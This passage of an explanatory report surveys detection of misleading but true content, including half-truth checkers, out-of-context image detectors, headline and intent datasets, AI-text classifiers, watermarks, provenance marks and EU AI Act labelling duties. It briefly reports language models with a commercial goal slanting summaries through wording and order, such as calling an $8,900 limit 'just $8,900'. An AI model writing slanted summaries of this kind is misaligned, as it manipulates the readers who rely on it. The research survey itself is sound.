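None of these tests selected claims for being machine-written. PolitiFact-Hidden and AVeriTeC contain short claims that circulated in public, while language models often produce whole summaries. TRACER assumes a claim has one clear implied message, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real claims can be vague or imply several. A summary of an insurance plan, for example, may imply different things about the plan's price, its risks and the insurer.

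The bigger problem is that AI-written slant often omits nothing. In *JANUS*, models with a commercial goal still included over 98% of the unfavourable facts and changed mainly the wording and the order. TRACER's first step would mark nearly all of those facts as presented, leaving almost no hidden evidence to examine. TRACER would then normally keep the original verdict, and the summary that called an $8,900 limit "just $8,900" would pass. Omission detectors are better suited to summaries of long documents.

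Researchers have begun to build tests for related problems. *MisleadQA* (2026) cites TruthTrap (2026), a bilingual benchmark of factually correct but misleading information. It concerns question answering, where a system must give an answer rather than judge someone else's claim.

The models in the half-truth tests are also weak by current standards. TRACER and RADAR ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably avoid many of their mistakes. In 28 of the 50 RADAR errors that Tang and colleagues reviewed, the system had overlooked an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a percentage range or a specific group. In another 15, it had interpreted a key term inconsistently during the debate.

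Larger models don't always do better. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, with extra claims from the cherry-picking and "not enough evidence" classes. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. Even the larger models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the best commercial systems.

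Better models also can't remove disagreement over the labels. Whether a claim is "true" or "mostly true" depends on how much a missing detail matters, and PolitiFact's editors had to judge this case by case. A system could find every relevant fact about the utility bills and still label the claim differently than the editors did, depending on how it weighed the speaker's failure to mention Bush.

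## Tests on images, headlines and intent

A true caption can mislead readers when it appears under the wrong photograph, and so can a true headline, because many readers never open the article. A fact-checker that reads only the caption or the headline misses both problems. Some detectors compare the text with the image or the article, and others try to judge the author's intent or how much harm a post could do.

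### Genuine photographs with the wrong caption

Researchers call a real photograph "out of context" when it is presented as showing something else. Software that looks for edited pixels can't catch this. Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *D-SECURE* that fact-checking software that searches the web may confirm a claim but miss a swapped face in the photograph. They therefore run both kinds of software on the same post.

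An out-of-context detector typically works like this:

1. It searches the web with the caption to find related images, and with the image to find related text.
2. A model such as OpenAI's CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. CLIP's training gives similar vectors to pictures and texts that belong together.
3. The software measures how similar the vectors are.
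4. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, predicts from these similarities whether the caption belongs to the image.

The usual measure for the third step is cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The image, the caption, the retrieved image and the retrieved text form six pairs, so the classifier gets six similarity scores. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) found in *Similarity over Factuality* that a simple classifier using only these six scores did about as well as much more complicated systems.

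An early benchmark for this task is *NewsCLIPpings* (2021), by Grace Luo and colleagues. They took captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, the Washington Post and USA Today, and used software to pair some captions with photographs from similar stories. One caption about a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors is paired with a photograph of flood victims wading towards a boat. The standard version has 85,360 pairs, half of them mismatched.

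Papadopoulos and colleagues' best system, AITR, judged 93.3% of the image-caption pairs in the test correctly, but they didn't think it was checking facts. The similarity between image and caption was enough for 80.7% accuracy without web search. Searching helped because the genuine pairs came from four very popular news sites, so the search engine often returned the original article. AITR could learn that a pair is genuine if the search results look just like it.

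On VERITE, a set of 1,000 examples checked by people, the AITR system recognised 92% of truthful image-caption pairs and 69% of pairs in which a true caption accompanied the wrong image. It detected only 13% of "miscaptioned" images, where the caption gives the wrong person, date or event.

A Facebook post miscaptioned a photograph of refugees on Lesbos as the migrant caravan. A caption about migrants walking to a border suits a picture of refugees, so their similarity is high. In VERITE, the median similarity between image and caption was 0.31 for truthful pairs and 0.29 for miscaptioned ones. Miscaptioned posts resembled the retrieved text more than truthful posts did (0.46 against 0.32), perhaps because the search found other pages that repeated the false caption.

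### Recent results and missing evidence

*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) compared ten methods on three benchmarks. The table adds the accuracy a system would get by giving every pair the more common label.

| Benchmark | Test pairs | Same label for every pair | Best rival, TRUST-VL | SAFE-MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 5,000, half mismatched by software | 50.0% | 90.1% | 91.5% |
| VERITE | 1,000, of which 662 mislead | 66.2% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
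| XFacta | 2,160 real-world posts, half false | 50.0% | 83.4% | 86.4% |

SAFE-MR's 77.4% on VERITE is only 11 points higher than the score from labelling every item misleading. Ni merged VERITE's two misleading categories, so the score doesn't show whether SAFE-MR avoids AITR's weakness with miscaptioned images. It's also unclear whether the 91.5% on NewsCLIPpings is an improvement, because AITR's published score in 2024 was 93.3%, but it scored 88.2% when Ni reran it on a different split of the data.

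SAFE-MR's main contribution is to separate whether a post is false from whether there is enough evidence to decide. Ni illustrates this with a real aerial photograph of a flood and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report about flooding in City A is relevant, but it doesn't show that this photograph was taken there. The photograph's original record is enough to show that the caption is false, because it places the scene in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018.

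SAFE-MR ranks its answers by

q = s × (1 − u)

where s is the estimated probability that the evidence is sufficient and u is the uncertainty of the true-or-false verdict. When it answered only the top 80% of cases, 8.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13.8% when a system ranked cases by confidence alone. A platform could send the remaining 20% to human reviewers.

Missing evidence is a serious problem for all these systems. When Ni removed all the retrieved material, SAFE-MR's accuracy on a sample of 600 posts fell from 84.6% to 64.3%. In practice, a search can also return nothing, as *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports of the reverse image search in one working system.

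In tests for *XFacta* (2025), using the caption to search for images gave higher accuracy overall, but using the image to search for text was better at detecting out-of-context posts. This is probably because a search for "migrant caravan" returns pictures that look much like the Lesbos photograph, while a search for the photograph itself may lead to the 2015 original.

Scores are lower when a system must also justify its answer. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with real-world claims that combine images and text. A correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence was good enough, and the winner scored 0.5455.

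Good results on NewsCLIPpings may not carry over to this kind of work. *RW-Post* (2026) found that specialised detectors beat general fact-checking systems on NewsCLIPpings, as would be expected if the detectors had learned patterns specific to that benchmark. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (2025) that such detectors tend to do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of news.

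Stronger general models can often judge an image without a caption. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the facts supported the situation in an image, whether it was made by a camera or an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 75.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on supported and refuted images. With search and image-inspection tools, this rose only to 78.1%, but the share of answers that met a strict standard of evidence rose from 3.7% to 50.5%. The refuted images included generated scenes of things that never happened, so these scores don't show how well GPT-5.5 would recognise a genuine photograph with a false story attached.

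Recent models may also flag too many claims. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on claims from the first quarter of 2026, and found that many of the models were strongly biased towards rating claims as "compromised". A provenance mark could help with old photographs by recording when a camera took them, but Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) note in *Industrialized Deception* that such marks establish origin rather than truth.

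### Headlines that leave out what the article explains

On social media, people often see only a headline and a picture. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that users share more than 75% of links without clicking. In the paper's opening example, the headline and image suggest a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that aggressive operations are affecting ordinary immigrants.

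Li and colleagues built a benchmark, MM-Misleading, from 6,000 headline-image pairs, half of them misleading. Language models produced the labels in three steps.

1. The model received only the headline and image, and described what they showed and what they implied about the event.
2. It then received the full article and described the event again.
3. It compared the two descriptions. If the preview had left out something that changed the nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone, the model labelled the preview misleading.

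This resembles checking an implied claim, but the system doesn't have to guess where to find the missing context. It is in the article.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which the two models agreed. Three people then checked the test set and agreed with the labels more than 94% of the time. The benchmark's labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the filter probably removed many borderline previews. Detectors would likely score lower on an ordinary news feed, which would include them.

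The researchers trained their own detector, OMGuard, from Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In training, the model received both descriptions of the event and learned to produce a verdict and a reason. In use, it writes the two descriptions itself before deciding. The table compares OMGuard with other versions of Qwen3-VL. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for the 1,000 test previews.

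| System | Precision | Recall | Misleading previews found, of 500 | Other previews wrongly flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model | 0.89 | 0.42 | 210 | 25 |
| 8B model with "thinking" | 0.69 | 0.71 | 355 | 160 |
| 235B model | 0.96 | 0.76 | 380 | 20 |
| OMGuard (8B, trained) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 440 | 80 |

OMGuard found more than twice as many misleading previews as the model it started from. It found 60 more than the 235B model but also wrongly flagged 60 more, so both were 86% accurate. Which model is better depends on how common misleading previews are. If one in ten previews were misleading, about 38% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, compared with about 68% of the 235B model's.

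Part of OMGuard's advantage may come from learning the labellers' standards. It was trained on 5,000 examples from the pipeline that produced the test, while the 235B model was not. But when Li and colleagues trained the 8B model on the labels alone, its recall was 0.75, so learning to explain the gap between the two impressions seems to have helped too.

A language model sorted the misleading cases into categories drawn up by two experts, and 67% fell under missing background or conditions. Many of these should be easy to fix. OMGuard can rewrite a headline using at most three extra words, and detecting and correcting together succeeded in 75% of cases, compared with 27% for the untrained 8B model when it was free to change the style. Among misleading previews in general, free rewriting succeeded in 88% of cases where the text caused the problem and 46% where the image did.

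The method treats the article as the full story. If a newspaper's article omits the same fact as its headline, the two impressions will match and OMGuard will find nothing wrong. It would have the same trouble with the council leaflet about the high street, because the leaflet has no accompanying article to compare it with.

A machine-written summary, however, often has a source document. A system could compare the impression the summary gives with the one the source gives, which might catch slanted wording as well as omissions. The insurance summary that called an $8,900 limit "just $8,900" left nothing out, but readers of the plain list of facts might worry more about the cost. MM-Misleading contains only news previews, so someone would need to test this comparison on summaries.

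### Intent that researchers assign

To train a detector of harmful intent, researchers need examples whose intent is known. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the intent themselves. They started with 2,000 news items and had GPT-4o play both honest and malicious authors, each with an intended effect on the audience and a plan to achieve it. The resulting dataset, DeceptionDecoded, contains 12,000 image-caption pairs, each with the original article for reference. One misleading caption attributes broken icebergs to secret underwater nuclear tests.

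The researchers tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. When GPT-4o had the image, the caption and the original article, it recognised 93.3% of the captions with major distortions and 70.2% of those with subtle ones. Without the article, these figures fell to 51.6% and 21.8%. The models were also worse at recognising misleading images than misleading captions.

GPT-4o was also very sensitive to its instructions. Its accuracy on misleading items fell from 71.1% to 29.3% when the prompt suggested that the news was reliable. A developer who tells a detector to assume good faith could therefore accidentally make it miss many misleading items.

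These tests are weaker evidence about intent than the labels suggest. Wu and colleagues describe the misleading versions as adding unsupported claims or implications, so a model can spot them by comparing the caption with the article. Most models did better when told to look for such inconsistencies than when told to consider what the item implied. DeceptionDecoded includes no malicious author who publishes an accurate caption to hurt someone, so it can't test whether a model recognises malinformation.

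In the image experiments, Wu and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-image-1 simulate a malicious creator without explicitly asking for misinformation, and it produced convincing manipulations in all 200 cases. They didn't run matching requests for misleading but accurate material, so the result doesn't show whether that material is easier or harder to obtain than manipulated images.

### A dataset where true articles have no intent

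Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, used real articles and human judgement instead. Their dataset, MALINT, contains 1,600 English articles from about 50 sources. Annotators trained by fact-checking experts first decided whether each article was credible or disinformation. If it was disinformation, they marked which of five aims it served:

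- undermining public institutions
- changing political views
- undermining international organisations and alliances
- promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms
- promoting anti-scientific views

In the first round, two annotators agreed on credibility for about 85% of articles and on intent for about 65%. They then discussed their disagreements, and the final agreement between supervisors was above 95%. The first-round figures are a better measure of how hard the task is for someone working alone. However, agreement on intent was also harder to reach because annotators could choose any combination of five labels.

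The best F1 scores for detecting individual aims ranged from 0.50 for changing political views to 0.74 for promoting anti-scientific views, well above the 0.12 to 0.28 for random guessing. Modzelewski and colleagues also found that language models detected disinformation better when they analysed intent, with an average improvement of 9% over competing methods in English.

However, they define malicious intent as a generalisation of a "disinformation narrative", meaning a pattern that recurs across disinformation articles. An article claiming that NATO will drag peaceful countries into war could count as undermining alliances whether its author was a paid propagandist or a frightened pacifist. The classifier learns to identify what an article attacks, which may be useful, but it has no information about why the author wrote it.

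MALINT also excludes malinformation by design. Annotators never labelled the intent of credible articles because, in the researchers' words, credible content "by its nature, is free of such intent". Suppose a website accurately publishes a politician's stolen medical records to humiliate them. An annotator who checks the facts would have to call the article credible, so it would get no intent label. A classifier trained on MALINT would learn to treat accurate articles as harmless.

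MALINT can include true but misleading content, because its definition of disinformation covers "misleading information" as well as false information. But this content has no separate label in MALINT or in the tests of OmiGraph.

### Truth and harm as separate labels

*DariMis* labels truth and harm separately. Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages. They labelled each video as misinformation, partly true or true, and rated its harm as low, medium or high. "Partly true" covers accurate elements in a misleading context, selective omission and exaggerated framing.

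| | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 919 | 786 | 377 |
| Partly true | 4,329 | 1,136 | 70 |
| True | 1,591 | 16 | 0 |

Partly true videos made up 60.0% of the collection. The researchers chose the channels and search terms, some of them related to conspiracy theories, so this is not an estimate for YouTube as a whole. A partly true video may also include false claims, so the category is broader than misleading true content.

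Baktash and colleagues emphasise that 55.9% of misinformation videos had at least medium harm, compared with 1.0% of true ones. They argue that a truth classifier can help moderators find harmful videos without a separate harm detector. This works fairly well for the most serious cases, because 377 of the 447 high-harm videos were misinformation. But partly true videos accounted for 1,206 of the videos with medium or high harm, slightly more than misinformation did. A moderator who reviewed only the videos labelled as misinformation would miss about half of those with at least medium harm, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

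The near-absence of harmful true videos partly follows from the definitions. A video has medium harm if it could do moderate harm "if believed", which fits a bad health tip but not someone's home address, which is dangerous to publish because it's correct. The high-harm examples are fabricated medical guidance, incitement to violence and destabilising institutions, and the researchers looked mainly for videos about news, health, politics and similar topics. A collection built this way would contain few videos that expose private information, and annotators following the guidelines might rate one as low harm.

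Separate labels are still better for studying malinformation than MALINT's design, because they at least allow a true video to receive a high harm rating. A future dataset could define harm by what might happen to the person in the video as well as to viewers who believe it.

ParsBERT, a language model trained on Persian, identified 83% of the partly true videos from their titles and descriptions alone. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, while labeling every video partly true would have been about 60% accurate. Moderators can't learn from its output which fact a video omitted, and it may rely on topics or sensational phrasing common in such videos.

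### Detectors that can catch malinformation

The tools most likely to catch malinformation in the strict sense come from privacy and safety work rather than fact-checking. They scan for private information, known intimate images or abusive language, without checking whether a post is true.

A personal-data detector searches text for information such as phone numbers, addresses, bank details and medical information. Simple patterns work for some of these, such as payment card numbers, which have a fixed range of lengths and a final digit that the software can calculate from the others. Names and addresses vary more, so developers usually train a language model to recognise them in context.

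Finding personal data is easier than deciding whether publishing it is harmful. "Call Maria on this number to book a table" and "Call Maria on this number and tell her what you think of her" contain the same kind of data. A platform can reduce false alarms by checking whether the number belongs to a business or whether the post mentions a private individual, but the software can rarely determine whether Maria agreed to share it. It would flag names in a whistleblower's memo as readily as in a blackmailer's. Flagging them may be useful if the platform then asks the poster to black out bystanders' names, but much less useful if it deletes the memo.

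Hash-matching helps with intimate images. Software reduces an image to a short string of bits, called a perceptual hash, that changes little when someone resizes or slightly recompresses the picture. When a user uploads a new image, the platform computes its hash and counts the bits that differ from each hash on a list of known images:

match if d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t

Here d is the number of differing bits and t is a threshold the platform chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people compute the hash on their own device, so they can report an intimate image to participating platforms without sending anyone the image.

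Hash matching works just as well for a genuine photograph as for a fake one. Its main weakness is that it only recognises images already on the list. It can stop an ex-partner from reposting a photograph that the victim has reported, but not from posting a new one that the victim doesn't know about. Heavy cropping or editing can also change the hash too much for a match.

Harassment classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon trained one to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It did about as well as the combined judgement of three crowd workers, a good result for a task on which people often disagree.

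Recognising an insult is different from recognising a harmful disclosure. "She finishes work at six and walks home along the canal" contains no insult, threat or address, but it could put a woman in danger if her stalker reads it. A classifier trained on personal attacks would probably let it through, and a personal-data detector might too. As with the leaked memo, a detector can't judge the harm from the text alone, because the same sentence would be harmless in a message to a friend who had offered her a lift. A platform may hold earlier messages that show harassment, but it would have to examine people's private communications to use them.

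## Tests of AI-text classifiers, watermarks and labels

Software can sometimes detect whether a machine wrote a post, but it can't determine from the text alone whether the post will hurt someone. AI companies, platforms and the European Union have put a lot of work into detecting machine-written text, although the results have little bearing on whether a post misleads.

### How software recognises machine writing

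A statistical detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The detector then combines the probabilities into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability that the model assigned to word wᵢ. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. But formulaic human writing, such as a standard letter from a landlord, also has low perplexity, so this kind of detector can wrongly flag it as AI-generated.

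A trained detector is a neural network that learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. It uses whatever patterns separate the two in its training data, and those patterns may not hold for text from a newer model or on a different subject.

A watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding words split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, and the model leans slightly towards green. Someone with the key can later count the green words. If a text has T words, g of them green, the test is

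z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far g is above the half that chance would give. With 130 green words out of 200, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score as high by luck. With 13 out of 20, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, and about one unmarked text in eight would do as well. A watermark of this strength would therefore work for an article but not for a short post. Thorough rewriting also removes it.

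### Error rates on student work

In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) tested whether a language model can act as the detector. They collected student answers to four exercises from a first-year programming course in Auckland and had GPT-4o produce 300 answers to each. Some prompts were plain, some told it to sound like a student, and some also asked for typing errors or beginners' bugs. The detector then judged every answer ten times. The table shows its mistakes when it had to answer yes or no.

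| Exercise | Student answers wrongly flagged | Plain GPT-4o answers missed | GPT-4o answers with typos or bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective writing | 16.8% | 36.2% | 93.8% |
| One-sentence answer | 66.7% | 69.6% | 99.6% |
| Programming task 1 | 1.2% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| Programming task 2 | 2.8% | 57.9% | 64.7% |

The detector was wrong more often than right on the one-sentence answers. These were also the closest in length to social media posts, with the students' answers averaging 92 characters and GPT-4o's plain ones 215. On the reflective writing, the detector missed nearly all of GPT-4o's work when the model was told to make typing errors and write informally.

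The detector did better when it gave a percentage instead of a yes or no. If you picked one student reflection and one plain GPT-4o reflection at random, the GPT-4o one would get the higher percentage about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. When the GPT-4o reflections contained typing errors, this fell to about 57%, little better than chance. The percentages were also generally far too high. Students' own work averaged 60% to 74%, depending on the exercise, so a teacher who treated anything above 50% as proof of cheating would have accused many honest students.

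These figures come from one detector and one course, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A detector trained for the task may do much better. Leinonen and Denny cite a system that recognised ChatGPT's answers to beginners' programming exercises with over 90% accuracy, but they also cite evidence that commercial detectors such as GPTZero give inconsistent results.

### A perfect classifier and 1,000 posts

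Suppose a platform has an AI-text classifier that never makes a mistake, and 50 of the platform's 1,000 AI-written posts mislead. The classifier flags all 1,000. If moderators treat each flag as a sign that the post misleads, they will be right 5% of the time. Improving the classifier cannot raise this figure, because it already identifies AI text without error.

The classifier also misses every misleading post that a person wrote. If people wrote another 1,000 posts and 50 of those mislead too, the classifier catches only 50 of the 100 misleading posts, a recall of 50%. Flagging half of the 2,000 posts at random would have the same expected precision and recall.

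A flag helps identify misleading posts if AI-written posts mislead more often than others. If only 10 of the 1,000 human posts mislead, the classifier's recall for misleading posts rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%. Moderators would then find misleading posts five times as often among flagged posts as among the rest, so it would be sensible to check flagged posts first. But precision is still 5%, so a platform that hid or demoted all flagged posts would do the same to 950 accurate ones.

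Real platforms don't know these proportions, partly because authorship is hard to establish. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) collected 112 possible cases, and even professional fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI's involvement in only 33 of them.

### Fake-news detectors that learn style

Some fake-news detectors have confused the two questions without being designed to. These neural networks learn from articles labelled real or fake and don't look up evidence.

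Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten networks to detect fake news, using real and fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. In tests on two datasets, one mainly of celebrity gossip and one of political news, the networks caught at least 97.9% of the fakes by ChatGPT but only 30% to 78% of those by people.

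The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. The networks classified only 24% to 60% of the paraphrases as real. RoBERTa-Large, one of the networks, correctly classified 81% of the human-written real gossip articles but only 24% of the paraphrased ones. Two of the researchers compared 200 paraphrases with their originals and found them about equally readable and authentic. A separate measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.95 out of 1. Since the content had hardly changed, the networks' classifications depended mostly on style.

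This happened largely because the training data contained no real machine-written articles, so a network could label every machine-written article fake without making an error in training. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training data, the share of real machine-written news recognized as real rose to between 88% and 97%. Detection of human-written fakes also improved in 19 of 20 comparisons, probably because the networks could no longer use machine authorship as a sign that an article was fake.

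The networks are now dated, but a developer who collects machine-written examples mainly from propaganda sites will teach a new detector the same mistake. The DeceptionDecoded dataset avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote as both honest and malicious authors.

Later work found that style can mislead detectors in other ways. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) showed that the F1 of text-based fake-news detectors falls sharply when a language model rewrites articles in a different style. An author of fake news can exploit this by asking a model for the tone of a respectable newspaper. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes 2025 research which found that detectors also use sentiment, topic and word predictability as shortcuts, and that they performed much worse when researchers manipulated these features. Real articles may also use emotional language to attract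 readers, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy.

The same paper cites two older studies that help explain the problem. In 2018, researchers used style to tell highly partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, but their F1 for telling fake news from real was only 0.46. In 2020, others found that style could identify machine-written text but couldn't separate legitimate uses of a language model from misleading ones. If a model writes both a plain summary of an insurance plan and a sales pitch for it, machine style gives a detector no good basis for flagging only one of them.

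### Content Credentials and SynthID

Provenance marks avoid guessing from style. The two best-known systems are Content Credentials, which are signed records, and SynthID, which is a watermark.

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They work roughly like this:

1. The camera or program attaches a record of how it made the file. Editing software can add later changes.
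2. It computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key.
3. Anyone's software can recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has altered the file or the record without signing the change, the check fails.

The provenance record can be detailed, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading a file, resizing it, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove the record.

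SynthID, from Google DeepMind, embeds an invisible signal in the content itself, such as an image's pixels, which a detector can pick up. The signal is more likely than attached metadata to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information. A check can show that a particular company's tool made or edited an image, but not the image's full history.

SynthID and Content Credentials both spread quickly in May 2026. On 19 May, OpenAI announced that images from its products would carry both, and previewed a public tool that checks for them. It added audio in July, and text in the EU in October. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Google extended its checks across Search, Chrome, its Gemini app and Pixel phones. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos. An earlier Google post,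 *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, gave a figure of 20 billion pieces of content. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) reports that by July, Google's partners on SynthID also included Apple, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs.

A missing mark is weak evidence that content was made without AI, because someone may have removed the mark or used a generator that never added one. OpenAI's tool therefore gives no definite answer when it finds no mark.

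Platforms also ignore many provenance marks. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The researchers also had experts examine 500 public posts on sensitive subjects. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated media that could pass as authentic.

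Better labelling wouldn't fix a false caption. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of people queuing outside a bank because its cash machine has broken. The camera signs the file, including the correct time and place. Someone then posts the photograph with the caption "Savers rush to withdraw their money". The signature is still valid because adding a separate caption doesn't change the file. A more careful poster could write "The queue outside the bank this morning", which is true, and leave readers to assume there is a bank run.

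The signed record can help when a caption gives the wrong date or place, as with the Lesbos photograph. In the bank example, the date and place are right, and only a reporter who asked people why they were queuing could correct the story.

A valid provenance record can make malinformation more harmful. If a victim's ex-partner posts a private photograph that carries the camera's digital signature, the victim can't plausibly claim it is fake.

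### What labels do to belief

A provenance check helps ordinary readers only if someone shows them the result, usually as a label. Labels can affect belief in accurate content as well as false content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites experiments by several groups, including Altay and Gilardi (2024), which found that people rate the same text as less accurate when it is labeled as AI-written. The paper reports a similar drop in a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, although the labels had limited wider effects.

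The drop in trust is a problem because these labels don't indicate whether the content is accurate. A hospital that disclosed using AI to draft correct advice about heatstroke would lose some readers' trust, while a person who wrote wrong advice without AI would not. However, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, also cites research in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

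Labels can also change how people treat content that has none. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with true and false claims, some illustrated with labelled AI images and others with human-made images. The labels made people less likely to believe claims with AI images, whether the claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, much as the fake-news detectors used style. This is a particular problem with recontextualised photographs, which are usually human-made, so the missing label would make the false claims attached to them more believable.

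An experiment's design can hide these side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* criticises an earlier study in which every image was both AI-generated and misleading. In such a test, any label that makes people more suspicious appears to work.

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made (for example, "AI-generated"), from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. According to the summary of their findings in *Unspectacular Feed*, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but process labels alone had little effect on people's intention to engage with posts. Harm labels, or labels that combined both messages, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

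A harm label would suit misleading true content better than an "AI-generated" label, and it could cover human-written half-truths as easily as machine-written ones. However, it is harder to assign, because a platform can add "AI-generated" automatically when it finds a watermark, while adding "misleading" requires a person or system that can recognise an important omission. Half-truth detectors still make too many mistakes to do this alone.

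Small changes in wording can affect whether people think a label describes how content was made or whether it is meant to mislead. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews research in which people correctly linked "AI generated" with how content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that it was deliberately misleading. A platform that labels a harmless edited photograph "manipulated" is therefore accusing the person who posted it of trying to mislead people, even if the platform doesn't intend to.

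Explaining why AI was used may soften the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that Li and Lu found people responded better to a generated news image when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used AI to save money. Generated images still reduced trust in the outlet compared with photographs.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now makes labels partly a legal matter. It sets transparency duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains each group's duties.

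| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect it as AI-made | Standard editing, source code, some industrial uses |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Label them visibly | A lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works |
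| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label it visibly | Text that has had human review or is under editorial control |

Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the rules to give providers whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That deadline has passed. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

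A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the marking and labelling duties. More than 180 organisations had signed it when the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing gives companies more legal certainty, while those that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

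These rules mostly concern how content was made. The definition of a deepfake comes closest to a test of deception, because it covers only media that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The duty to label text has no such condition. An accurate AI-written article about a new tax needs a visible label if nobody has reviewed it. Suppose, though, that the council in the high-street example had used AI to write its leaflet, which gave three favourable facts and left out the injuries on the parallel streets. The council wouldn't have to label the leaflet if an official with relevant knowledge had carefully reviewed the text before publication.

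Private individuals are also largely outside the labelling duty, because someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on social media isn't a deployer under the Act. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that labelling by platforms therefore remains essential. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but doesn't directly require it.

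In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a researcher at the think tank Interface objects that a label doesn't show whether content is accurate, misleading or manipulative. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, adds that an image can influence people even after they learn that AI made it. The objection is fair, though Article 50 of the AI Act isn't meant to do that much. A visible label helps someone who would otherwise take a generated video for real footage. But Article 50 requires no label when someone posts an ex-partner's real address or a genuine photograph with a false caption.

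## Data from platforms and fact-checkers

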